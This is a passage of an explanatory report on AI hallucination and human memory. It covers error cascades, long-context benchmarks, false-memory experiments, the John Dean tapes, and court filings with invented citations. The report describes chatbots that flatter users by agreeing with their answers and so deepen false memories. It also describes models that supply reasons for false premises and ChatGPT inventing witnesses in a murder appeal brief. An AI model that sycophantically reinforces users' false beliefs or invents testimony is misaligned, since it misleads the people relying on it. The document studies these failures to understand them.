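Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how errors follow one another in ordinary long answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model he tested, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was unsupported, compared with 1.71 times in a model with 8 billion parameters. The pattern held when he looked only at answers containing both supported and unsupported claims, which partly controls for some topics being harder than others.

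Larger models weren't less accurate, though the paper's title makes them sound less reliable. On questions based on LongFact, the smallest model's error rate rose from 63% at the start of an answer to about 72% at the end, while the largest model's rose from 11% to about 28%. The largest model's accuracy declined faster, but its error rate at the end of an answer was still less than half the smallest model's at the start.

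Chakrabarti also found that a model's uncertainty about the next token jumped at the first unsupported claim, then fell by half within one token. This may be why a false claim that follows from an earlier one can look confident.

These results are compatible with the finding that a wrong birth date doesn't affect the rest of a biography. Little else in Harrison Ford's life story depends on his exact date of birth, but a model that begins an answer with "Yes, there was such a senator" then has to name one. Similarly, a model that begins "Yes, Geoffrey Hinton signed the pause letter" could easily go on to give false reasons for his signing, whereas if it begins by misdating the letter, the names that follow may be unaffected.

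### Errors carried from one reply to the next

Earlier replies stay in the context, so a model can also build on mistakes it made several questions ago. Fan and colleagues found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation. Error rates generally rose from one reply to the next on tasks that required citations, but fell on coding tasks, apparently because the follow-up questions there were narrower.

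*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) found that in medical conversations based on real patients' questions, GPT-5 was wrong 38.6% of the time after a wrong reply, but 6.3% of the time after a correct one. Some of this gap must come from difficult cases, which can produce two wrong replies without the first causing the second.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested the cause more directly by inserting errors into a model's record of its earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Larger models also got worse, although length alone affected them less. The thinking versions of Qwen3 did not get worse as errors were added.

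Errors also become harder to find when one AI agent passes its work to another. The claim that Hinton signed the pause letter is easy to look up, but it is harder to know what to check if a later agent turns it into "the founders of the field supported a pause". *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed false claims through a chain of four agents, from a raw fact at the first stage to an approved conclusion at the fourth. Checking the text at every handoff, instead of only at the end, lowered the survival rate of false claims by 42 percentage points but made the result somewhat less coherent.

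### Finding a detail in a long input

Developers measure the length of an input in tokens, and 32,000 tokens is roughly 24,000 English words. The simplest way to test whether a model can use that much text is to hide one sentence in it and ask about that sentence. Researchers call this a needle-in-a-haystack test, and they move the sentence around to see whether its position affects the answer.

Early models did worse when the information they needed was in the middle of a long input, according to work by Nelson Liu and colleagues, first circulated in 2023 and cited by Zhao and colleagues. The effect depends on the model and the length of the input. Sadi and colleagues planted a false statement in texts of 31 lines. Small transformer models repeated it about equally often wherever it appeared, while Mamba models, which have a different design, repeated it least often when it was in the middle.

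All but the smallest transformer repeated the false statement at least 94% of the time, usually even when they had answered correctly without the text. Reading a text accurately therefore doesn't protect against errors in it, such as Sam Altman's forged signature on the pause letter.

Needle tests are easier when the question and the hidden sentence share words, because the model can match one to the other. The NoLiMa test avoids such shared words. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the text states that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to connect the opera house with Dresden itself. The table gives accuracy figures from *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) for two small models on NoLiMa and on a more conventional question-answering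 test.

| Input length in tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, conventional questions | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, conventional questions | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |

Recall also depends on the other text in the input. *UNREAL* (2026) found that passages a search had selected as relevant to the question lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages, and that the gap grew as more passages were added. The pause letter's signatories are probably harder to find on a page that discusses several open letters about AI than on one that mentions only that letter.

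Tests with several similar items measure this difficulty directly. In OpenAI's MRCR, the model receives a long artificial conversation containing several replies to nearly identical requests, and has to reproduce one of the replies. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs". GPT-4.1 scored 46.3% on inputs of up to a million tokens with only two such items.

The version with eight items is harder, but scores on it rose quickly during 2026, and the best models have nearly solved it. In March, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) listed 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 at a million tokens, and 36.6% for GPT-5.4 between 512,000 and a million. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra, released later that year, scored 96.3% in the same range as GPT-5.4 and 100% between 256,000 and 512,000.

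### Details that aren't in the text

MRCR only tests recall of things that are in the text. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether models can identify what is missing from a text, and its subtitle is "Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing". One likely reason they can't is that attention picks out relevant tokens, and an omission leaves no token to pick out.

Another approach is to ask about something the documents never mention. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) put such questions to 35 models and counted how often they made up an answer. The researchers used the most favourable settings for each model, so these are best-case figures. With 32,000 tokens of documents, seven models made up answers less than 10% of the time, and 17 did so more than 25% of the time. With 200,000 tokens, no model stayed below 10%. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7% at the shorter length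 to 70% at the longer one.

Not every model made up more answers as the text got longer. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), Qwen3-Next-80B made up answers to 41% of such questions at 32,000 tokens, 10% at 128,000 and 15% at 200,000. The strongest commercial models of late 2026 may do much better, but a high MRCR score doesn't show that they do, because a model can get full marks without ever recognising that something is absent.

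### Three questions about a list of 1,000 names

Suppose a user pastes a list of 1,000 signatories into a chatbot. At about ten tokens per entry, the list takes 10,000 tokens, well within what current models accept. The pause letter's full list of 31,810 names would take over 300,000.

"Is Stuart Russell on this list?" is close to the original needle test, because the question contains the same words as the entry and one match is enough to answer it. Current models should rarely fail, although similar names could still cause errors.

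If a user asks whether Geoffrey Hinton is on this list, no single entry contains the answer, because he isn't on it. The model has to check all 1,000 entries and find no match, and it may be misled by another Geoffrey or by what it learned in training about Hinton and AI. Even a modest rate of false matches matters when most of the people a user asks about didn't sign. Suppose a model confirms 99% of real signatories but also wrongly confirms 10% of people who didn't sign. If a user asks about 100 people, 10 of whom signed, it will give about ten correct confirmations and nine false ones.

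The answer to "How many people are on this list?" depends on every entry. A model that answers immediately may give a plausible round number, or a total from a news report it was trained on. Having it number the names as it copies them helps, but skipping or repeating one name makes the final number wrong. A short program that counts lines avoids this problem.

Results for counting are harder to interpret than results for finding a detail, because a wrong total may come from a misread entry or from bad arithmetic, and the answer alone doesn't show which. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* includes questions that combine facts from several documents but leaves them out of its hallucination rates.

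### Recalling its own earlier replies

MRCR is the closest available test of whether a model can recall what it wrote earlier, because the model has to reproduce replies from an artificial conversation. GPT-6 Astra's scores suggest that the best models can do this accurately as long as the whole conversation is still in the context.

When a conversation gets too long, many systems replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary reads "we discussed who signed the pause letter", the names are gone. A model that is then asked which names it gave has to say that it no longer has them, look for them again or guess. If the summary contains a wrong name, the model may repeat it faithfully, since nothing left in the context contradicts it.

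There seem to be no published measurements of how accurately models recall details after compaction. Anthropic states that Claude Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its work by using its own notes. But notes that are good enough to finish a project can still omit a name that somebody asks about later.

### Artificial tests and real documents

Hidden-sentence tests are popular because researchers know where the answer is and can change the length of the input while keeping everything else the same. If a model fails one, users can't rely on it to find a single fact in a real document of that length.

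Passing a test that asks a model to find a planted sentence is weaker evidence than failing one. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which tests models on claims that readers wrote about whole books, points out that a planted sentence usually has nothing to do with the text around it and so stands out. In a real report, the sentence that matters resembles its neighbours, and a later page may qualify it. Finding the right passage may not be enough. The title of *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) states that performance drops with length even when the model retrieves the right information.

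Scores on long medical records are much lower than on MRCR. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests whether models can combine information from fragmented records, as people do when they review insurance claims. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, at 43.9%, and GPT-6 Astra reaches 41.7%. A model can find every relevant entry in a patient's file and still fail by drawing the wrong conclusion or leaving something out, so the two tests differ in more than whether the text is artificial or real.

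## Experiments on readers: what people remember of a text and whether they notice a false detail

People often repeat a model's answer from memory, in a meeting or in a document they write the next day. They may add a name that the answer never contained, or fail to notice that a name in the answer was false. Psychologists studied both kinds of mistake long before chatbots existed, so much of the best evidence doesn't involve AI.

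### How fast wording fades

An experiment published in 1967 had 96 people listen to 24 recorded passages. After each passage, they heard a test sentence and judged whether it was identical to one in the passage. The experimenter had either left the sentence unchanged, changed its meaning, or changed only its form, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one. The original sentence came just before the test, 80 syllables earlier, or 160 syllables earlier.

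With no delay, the listeners detected every kind of change well. After 80 syllables, less than half a minute of speech, they did little better than chance on changes of form but still detected most changes of meaning. So a reader who insists, a minute after reading an article, that it used certain words may well be wrong about the words but right about the meaning.

This experiment's result is harder to apply to names, because the listeners had only one short passage to remember. Replacing Bengio with Hinton changes what a sentence means, so by the standard of this experiment a listener should notice. But someone trying to recall a list of signatories weeks later has to choose among many names that fit the general meaning equally well.

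### A word that was never on the list

Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, showed that people will confidently recall a fitting word they never heard. They adapted a method that James Deese had published in 1959, which other researchers had mostly ignored. One list includes table, sit, legs, seat, sofa, cushion and stool. Every word is associated with "chair", which is not on the list.

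In the first experiment, Roediger read six lists of 12 words aloud to 36 students. After each list, they wrote down the words they remembered, with instructions not to guess. They recalled 65% of the words they had heard. They also wrote down the missing word for 40% of the lists, about as often as they recalled words from the middle of a list. Other wrong words appeared for only 14% of lists, so the students weren't guessing wildly.

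The students then rated words on a printed sheet from "sure it was new" to "sure it was old", where "old" meant the word had been on a list.

| Type of word | Judged old | Sure it was old |
|---|---|---|
| On a list | 86% | 75% |
| The missing word | 84% | 58% |
| Weakly related to a list | 21% | Close to 0% |
| Unrelated | 2% | Close to 0% |

The students were very good at rejecting unrelated words but almost unable to reject the missing words. At the end, Roediger read out the six missing words and asked who had recognised them on the sheet. Most students raised their hands for several.

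A second experiment, with 30 students and longer lists, produced false recall for 55% of lists. This time the students also said whether they remembered hearing each word, perhaps along with the speaker's voice or what they were thinking at the time, or simply knew it had been there. When they had tried to recall a list, they accepted the missing word 81% of the time, and in 72% of those cases they said they remembered hearing it. When they had done arithmetic instead, they accepted it 72% of the time and said they remembered hearing it in 53% of those cases. Trying to recall a list therefore strengthened false memories as well as true ones.

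One student in Roediger and McDermott's experiment noticed that the lists seemed designed to make her think of a missing word, and she never wrote one down. The researchers replaced her results with someone else's. This is only one case, but it suggests that knowing how the lists work may help people avoid recalling words that weren't there.

### What this predicts about a list of signatories

A list that includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell is likely to make an informed reader think of Geoffrey Hinton, just as "table" and "sofa" bring "chair" to mind. If the same process applies, many such readers will later falsely remember seeing Hinton's name on the list. Some will be sure of it, and a few may think they recall where on the page it was.

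Across Deese's lists, the frequency of false recall correlated at 0.87 with how often the listed words made other people think of the missing one. The direction of the association mattered, because some lists produced no false recall even though the missing word strongly evoked the listed words. Bengio's name should therefore be more likely than Steve Wozniak's to make readers falsely remember seeing Hinton's, and a reader who has never heard of Hinton should not make this mistake.

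In the first experiment, 2% of the false words came in the first fifth of what a student wrote down and 63% came in the last fifth. So if someone lists ten signatories from memory, the last few names are the most suspect. Biographies written by language models also become less accurate towards the end.

The effect may be weaker with a real letter. Roediger and McDermott built each list around one missing word, and for their first experiment they chose some of Deese's most effective lists. Nobody designed the pause letter's list around Hinton, and names like Elon Musk and Yuval Noah Harari call up other associations. Even lists made for the purpose vary in how well they work. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 of them. With some, 60% or more of the people tested falsely remembered the missing word, while others were far less effective.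 No published experiment seems to have used the signatories of an open letter.

### Remembering a detail but not where it came from

Hinton's name might also come from a real memory of a different document. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the standard framework for such errors. In this framework, people work out where a memory came from by what it is like, because the memory has no label recording its origin. A memory with plenty of sights, sounds and surroundings seems like something that happened, while one that consists mainly of their own reasoning seems like something they thought of.

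People make this judgment without noticing, and it is usually right. An encyclopedia entry, also called *Source Monitoring*, gives the everyday examples of deciding whether one took a pill or only thought about taking it, and whether one read a story in a tabloid or a news magazine. People make mistakes when two sources feel alike. A memory from the pause letter, for instance, has few features that would rule out the extinction statement as its source.

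Source monitoring may also explain the word-list results. The students may have thought of "chair" while listening and later mistaken the thought for hearing the word. Similarly, a reader who wonders during an article whether Hinton signed may later misremember the article as mentioning him.

Someone who reads a report and then discusses it with a chatbot has to tell apart two accounts of the same material, in similar prose and often on the same screen. They can easily remember a detail from the chatbot's account as coming from the report.

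### John Dean and the White House tapes

Researchers rarely have an exact record of what someone later tried to remember. In *John Dean's Memory*, Neisser (1981) studied one such case, from the Watergate scandal. John Dean, President Nixon's counsel, had helped to conceal the White House's part in a 1972 burglary of the Democratic Party's offices. In June 1973 he described dozens of meetings to a Senate committee, in a 245-page statement so detailed that some writers called him "the human tape recorder". The committee later discovered that Nixon had a tape recorder in his office. Neisser compared Dean's account of two conversations with transcripts of the tapes.

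The first meeting took place on 15 September 1972, when a grand jury had just charged only seven fairly minor figures. Dean testified that Nixon began by asking him to sit down and praising his handling of the case, and that he replied by warning Nixon that it might one day unravel. The transcript shows none of this at the start of the meeting. Nixon did compliment Dean later, in a striking phrase about putting his fingers in the leaks, but Dean forgot the phrase. Instead of warning Nixon, Dean assured him that nothing would "come crashing down".

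Neisser found that Dean got both the words and the gist of this conversation wrong. Dean was right about the more general facts that there was a cover-up, that Nixon knew about it, and that Nixon wanted it to succeed.

Dean remembered the first hour of a meeting on 21 March 1973 much better. He had prepared that hour as a report to the president, delivered it much as planned, and probably went over it in his mind afterwards. Even so, he embellished the famous remark he made in that hour about a cancer on the presidency. He told the senators he had warned that the cancer would kill the president, which he had not said.

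Nixon said several times that day that he could find a million dollars to pay the burglars for their silence. Dean remembered this but placed it in a meeting eight days earlier, and said he could "very vividly" recall Nixon rolling back his chair and leaning over to say it. The transcript of the earlier meeting has no such remark, so Dean had the wrong day even though he recalled the scene vividly.

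Neisser concluded that Dean's accurate memories were mostly of things he had rehearsed or heard repeatedly. Dean believed he was recalling single conversations, but he was recalling what many of them had in common. This suggests that readers who have seen a claim in many articles will remember it easily but have trouble linking it to a particular article.

Close questioning didn't reliably expose the errors. When Senator Howard Baker pressed for Nixon's exact words, Dean admitted he couldn't recall one of the statements. Pressed further, he offered a compliment from Nixon and agreed it was close to the exact language. He also insisted he had used the word "contained", which appears nowhere in the transcript. Neisser thought the exchange may have made Dean more believable overall.

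Neisser suspected that Dean's ambition made his memory more self-serving than most people's, and the case covers only two conversations. It shows how wrong a confident and apparently sincere witness can be, but we can't infer from it how wrong witnesses usually are.

### When the chatbot supplies the false detail

A chatbot can give people false memories. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a crime. Three groups then answered questions about it, five of which presupposed something that hadn't happened. One group used a survey form, another used a scripted chatbot, and the third used a chatbot that ran on a language model and could respond to their answers. A control group had no interview.

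The language-model chatbot misled people in 36.4% of their responses to the misleading questions. It produced over three times as many false memories as the control group had, and 1.7 times as many as the survey did. The comparison with the survey is more useful, because the people who took it also faced misleading questions. A week later, the chatbot group had just as many false memories and was still more confident in them than the control group was in its own.

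The researchers had instructed this chatbot to agree with people's answers and reinforce them, so the figures don't describe an ordinary conversation with ChatGPT. But a model that tends to agree with its users could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. If a user asks why Hinton signed the pause letter, which he didn't sign, and the model gives a reason, the user now has an explanation for a false belief.

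A follow-up, *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), is closer to the problem of remembering a report because it used written articles. Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or a misleading summary of it, others discussed it with an honest or a misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. The misleading summary increased false memories of the article, and the misleading chatbot increased them more. Reading the correct version shortly beforehand didn't protect these readers, which is what one would expect if people remember content but forget where it came from.

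### Quoting an essay written with a model

Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) at MIT, in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, asked 54 people to write short essays. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third used neither. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group failed to quote a sentence from their own essay correctly, compared with two in each of the other groups.

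Critics have objected to the study's small sample and to its analysis of the brain recordings. These are serious objections to its broader claims about what AI does to the brain, especially since only 18 people returned for the final session. They matter less for the quotation result, because a difference between 15 of 18 and 2 of 18 is very unlikely to be chance.

The interpretation is less clear. Someone who pastes in a paragraph hasn't composed it, and the 1967 experiment showed that people remember little of the wording of text they have only read or heard. So the result might have been the same if a friend, rather than an AI, had written the paragraphs. People could also expect the question in later sessions and prepare for it. Even so, a person who produced a report with a model's help may know its details no better than any other reader, though colleagues will naturally treat them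 as the author.

### Whether readers notice a fabricated claim

Readers can miss a false detail even when they know the truth. When asked how many animals Moses took onto the ark, for example, people may not notice that the question should name Noah. Erickson and Mattson (1981), who introduced this question, found that people readily noticed the mistake when it named Nixon instead. People miss the error with Moses because he, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure with a connection to water. Similarly, readers would probably notice if a sentence listed Napoleon among the pause letter's signatories, but miss the error if it listed Hinton.

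Nahar and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested something similar with text from a language model. They showed 419 people answers that were genuine or contained a minor or a major hallucination. On average, people rated the genuine answers as most accurate, then those with minor hallucinations, then those with major ones. So readers can notice fabrication, but small errors, such as a wrong name in an otherwise accurate paragraph, are harder to see. A warning that answers might contain hallucinations lowered people's ratings of the false answers but had little effect on their ratings of the genuine ones.

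Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers rewrote the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

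Readers also respond differently to different kinds of hedge. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions along with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less and got more questions right. An impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Readers can evidently make use of expressed doubt, but most of the wrong answers in *Wrong with Confidence* didn't express any.

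All three experiments asked people to assess answers, which probably made them more suspicious than usual. People who read a summary because they need the information have less reason to question each name, so they could well do worse.

### Are models any worse than people?

Hinton cites Dean's testimony in arguing that chatbots make the same kind of mistakes as people. In StarTalk's *The Origins of Artificial Intelligence with Geoffrey Hinton*, he said that brains and language models both construct an answer from the strengths of their connections when someone asks, rather than storing events as files, and that they get some of the details wrong. He said that confabulating "makes them much more like people, not less like people", according to a transcript by The Singju Post.

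In the same interview, Hinton said that Dean had placed people in meetings they hadn't attended. Neisser's paper describes invented remarks, a remark credited to the wrong speaker and others moved to the wrong day, but it doesn't mention anyone being added to a meeting. Hinton may have had another account in mind, or he may have made the kind of error he was describing, by remembering the paper's main point and a false detail that fit it.

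The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*, replies that the same error can have different causes, and that what makes a model hallucinate isn't what makes him forget where he left his car keys. He also thinks the errors differ. A model once claimed that he owned a pet chicken called Henrietta, and he says he has never met a person who would make up something like that except as a joke. His first point is sound, and the experiments on familiarity signals inside models show how specific the causes can be. His second point is weaker, because some patients with brain damage sincerely describe bizarre events that never happened, and most of a model's errors are far more ordinary than the claim about the chicken.

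Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave language models psychologists' memory tests and found that the models, like people, falsely "remembered" related words that were missing from a list. The models also did worse with longer lists, but the order of the words affected them less than it affects people. This supports Hinton on behaviour but doesn't settle the argument about causes, because the students had to recall a list they could no longer hear, while a model normally has the whole list in its context.

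People and language models also both give little warning when they are wrong, at least where the wrong answer fits. When students in Roediger and McDermott's first experiment accepted a word that was on a list, they chose "probably" over "sure" about 13% of the time. When they accepted the missing word, they did so about 31% of the time. Given one true and one false memory, someone who used these ratings to pick the false one, and tossed a coin when the ratings matched, would be right about 59% of the time. In *Wrong with Confidence*, the equivalent figure for language models' wording on complete questions was 57%. The tasks are too different for the two-point gap to mean anything.

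People did show doubt when the wrong word fitted less well. The students accepted about a fifth of the weakly related words but were almost never sure of them, and they rejected nearly all the unrelated ones. Models seem to have more trouble than people in recognizing that something is unfamiliar. In *When the Text Is Silent*, they claimed to know between 5% and 20% of invented people. Most adults asked for a stranger's birthday would say they had no idea, without needing an incentive. This difference is likely but has not been measured directly, because no experiment covered here put the same factual questions to people and models and allowed both to decline.

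A model that has the document at hand can recall its details better than a person who has read it. Nobody could read 200,000 words of conversation once and then reproduce the second of several nearly identical poems, but the best models of late 2026 usually can. A person who wants to know whether a report mentioned Hinton may do better to give the report to a model than to trust their own memory, provided they then check the passage the model points to. If the model finds no passage, its answer is less reliable, because absences are hard to detect.

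A model's errors do more harm because they reach more people. A false memory like Dean's affects one witness, but a popular model can give the same wrong name to everyone who asks the question. Two people who got the name from the same model may then seem to confirm each other. People's errors aren't fully independent either. The students in the word-list experiments tended to falsely "remember" the same word, so if two colleagues both recall Hinton's name on the pause letter, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

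It also matters who can be questioned afterwards. Dean was under oath, and Baker got him to admit that he couldn't recall one of the statements. The Smithsonian writer may still have notes that would explain the claim about LeCun. A user can ask a chatbot where it got a name, but the reply is also generated text and may be as unreliable as the first answer.

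## Records from real use: invented citations, quotations and testimony

Judges can question whoever files a false document, so court records sometimes explain how an error got there. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has collected such records since April 2025 in a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. The database had 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Journalists, consultants and scientists have published similar errors, but they rarely have to explain them to a judge, so we usually know less about how those errors arose.

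### What the court database counts

Charlotin normally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, usually a nonexistent past decision cited to support an argument. "I can only cover cases where people got caught," Charlotin told Hiltzik (2025) in *AI ‘hallucinations’ are a growing problem for the legal profession*. Someone has to notice the error, and the judge has to mention it in a decision that Charlotin can find. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) notes that most US decisions come from state trial courts and don't appear in the usual legal search services.

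The United States accounted for 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed on 10 October 2026, according to the legal-software company Vaquill (2026). US court documents are easier to obtain than most, so this doesn't show that Americans are more careless. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis by the company LawDistrict, which found that 60% of the US cases involved people representing themselves rather than lawyers. Given that share and the article's own count of about 1,800 cases worldwide, the headline of Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) is wrong.

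LawDistrict also sorted 3,609 errors by type. Invented cases made up 53%, misleading descriptions of real cases 26%, and false quotations 20%. Invented cases are easy to produce because legal citations all follow the same format, as Charlotin explains in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). They are also the easiest type to catch, because a search for the case finds nothing. They may therefore make up a larger share of the errors courts notice than of all errors in filings.

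The database seldom shows which program produced an error. For most of the entries from early November 2025, Charlotin lists the AI tool as "implied" or "unidentified". Some of the misquotations may be human mistakes, which lawyers made long before chatbots existed. A few entries give more detail. One lawyer in Kentucky explained that he had researched relevant cases first, then entered them into ChatGPT and asked it to highlight favourable arguments. His filing contained three invented cases and two misrepresented ones. In Indiana, a plaintiff got permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index", which contained further hallucinations.

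### Whether such cases are becoming rarer

Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. A little over halfway through the fourth quarter, when Robert spoke to him, Charlotin had logged 117. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, also reported a fall in both the second and third quarters.

Earlier descriptions of the trend now look out of date. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, wrote in February, during the worst quarter so far, that the problem "shows no sign of abating". Legal Reader said the problem was accelerating because the first half of 2026 brought 574 US cases, more than the 526 in all of 2025. That comparison is correct, but a half-year total can't show whether the number had already begun to fall during those six months.

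Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* provides some support for this. It summarises a Nature report on an analysis of 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026, in which the newest models almost never cited academic sources that didn't exist. If the same is true of legal sources, the most common type of error in Charlotin's database should become rarer as people switch to newer models.

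Part of the fall may only reflect delay in finding cases, though. Between 10 October and 23 November the total rose by 150, but the database held only 117 cases from the fourth quarter. If both figures date from about the same time, at least 33 of the additions were cases from earlier quarters that Charlotin had only just found. The counts for the latest quarters will therefore probably rise as he finds more, although this seems unlikely to erase the whole decline.

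Errors may also be getting harder to notice. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* describes a real case cited for a point it doesn't support. A lawyer who looks up such a citation in KeyCite, a service for checking cases, will find the case, and a quick skim may show that it concerns a related area of law. If models now misdescribe real cases where they once invented them, the number of errors that courts catch could fall faster than the number that lawyers file.

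Charlotin thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but we can't calculate an error rate from his database alone. We would also need to know how many filings people prepared with AI, and how many of those contained errors that nobody caught.

### Invented witnesses in a murder appeal

In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court held the lawyer Stephen Aarons in contempt for filing a brief with made-up evidence. He was handling the appeal of Oscar Renee Sandoval, who was serving a life sentence for murdering the mother of his children. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". He admitted he hadn't verified the brief before filing it.

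According to the court's order, as described in Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), four of the witnesses in the brief didn't exist, including two police officers. The brief also attributed false testimony to three other people. In it, Danny Stanton testified that the defendant had threatened him, Linda Stanton described the threats to her husband, and Mariah Chavez described the shooter's clothing. The brief also misrepresented two of the court's own earlier decisions.

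Some of these errors are harder to find than others. Searching the transcript for the officers' names would have shown within seconds that they weren't there. The same search would find Chavez's name, and only someone who read her testimony would discover that she hadn't said what the brief claimed. Similarly, a fake signatory of the pause letter is easier to detect than a real one with the wrong employer.

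The case is also a warning about relying on models to read supplied text, since ChatGPT had been given the trial materials. It is unclear whether it processed the whole transcript, which could easily have been longer than it could handle at once. A computer-generated transcript may also contain errors, such as misheard names, but those would hardly account for four extra witnesses.

The court fined Aarons $5,000, referred him to a disciplinary board and struck out all the briefing in the appeal. A public defender took over, and Sandoval had to wait for new briefs because of errors that, according to Bot Mutiny, his lawyer had never told him about.

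### A law firm that had trained its lawyers

Aarons said he hadn't understood how far AI could hallucinate facts. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street law firm, apologised to a federal judge for a bankruptcy motion that contained hallucinations. The firm could not offer Aarons's excuse, because it advises OpenAI on the safe and ethical deployment of AI. The motion had about three dozen errors, according to Blaze News, which cites the New York Times, and several were reportedly fake passages attributed to real cases.

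The firm's letter to the judge, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm*, says lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use AI tools, and that the training tells them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Whoever prepared the motion ignored this. The firm also has a procedure for reviewing legal citations, but the reviewers missed the errors too. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found them. It had previously had to admit to AI errors of its own.

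According to the letter, some of the errors in the motion seem to have come wholly or partly from manual mistakes. When the firm rechecked its other filings in the case, it found clerical errors that it didn't think AI had caused. A close enough check will find mistakes in most long documents, and once a hallucination has turned up in one, people who already suspect AI may blame it for every error.

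Unlike most documents, court filings also have an opposing side with a strong reason to look for mistakes. The same errors in an internal memo might never have been noticed.

### Citations that are mostly right

A false citation is harder to spot when most of it is true. In April 2025 Anthropic's lawyers at Latham & Watkins filed an expert's statement in music publishers' copyright case against the company. They had used Claude to format a citation to a real academic article. The link, volume, page numbers and year were correct, but the title and authors were false. According to Hiltzik, Claude introduced wording errors elsewhere in the statement.

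The link led to a real article, and the year and page numbers matched, so a reader who clicked it might well have stopped checking. To find the error, the reader had to compare the title and the authors' names with those on the page, which feels unnecessary once everything else looks right. The automated check that passed the false claim about Hinton had a similar gap.

Latham called this an honest citation mistake, not a fabrication. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen doubted that description, saying there was "a world of difference between a missed citation and a hallucination". Both had a point. The expert had relied on a real article, but Claude produced false details for it, including the title, and the lawyers failed to catch them.

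Retellings can add confusion. Blaze News describes the case right after Sullivan & Cromwell's apology of April 2026 and dates it only "In May", so readers would naturally place it a year too late.

### How a summary becomes a quotation

In March 2026 the publisher Mediahuis suspended Peter Vandermeersch, a former head of its Irish business who was writing about journalism and society for the company. The Dutch newspaper NRC, which he had once edited, had found false quotations in 15 of his 53 blog posts. Euronews (2026) reported that he had attributed them to news articles and scientific studies in which they didn't appear. Seven of the people he quoted told NRC they had never made the statements, according to The Irish Times' *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist after admission of using AI material* (2026).

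Vandermeersch explained that he had summarised reports with ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's NotebookLM, and then worked from the summaries. He said he should have presented the words as paraphrases. A writer can turn a model's accurate paraphrase into a false quotation. Hinton, for example, called a pause "utterly unrealistic". A summary might say that, according to Hinton, a pause would never work. If a writer who has only the summary puts "would never work" in quotation marks, the quotation attributes to Hinton words he didn't say.

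The model can also present words as a direct quotation itself. In his apology, which Adevărul's *Preţul plătit de un jurnalist pentru folosirea AI* quotes in Romanian, Vandermeersch also says that language models produce quotations so irresistible that an author is tempted to use them. This suggests that a model wrote some of the false quotations as quotations. He also said that a few reflected his own interpretation of what people meant. Without the summaries, nobody else can tell how many of the false quotations came from a model and how many came from him.

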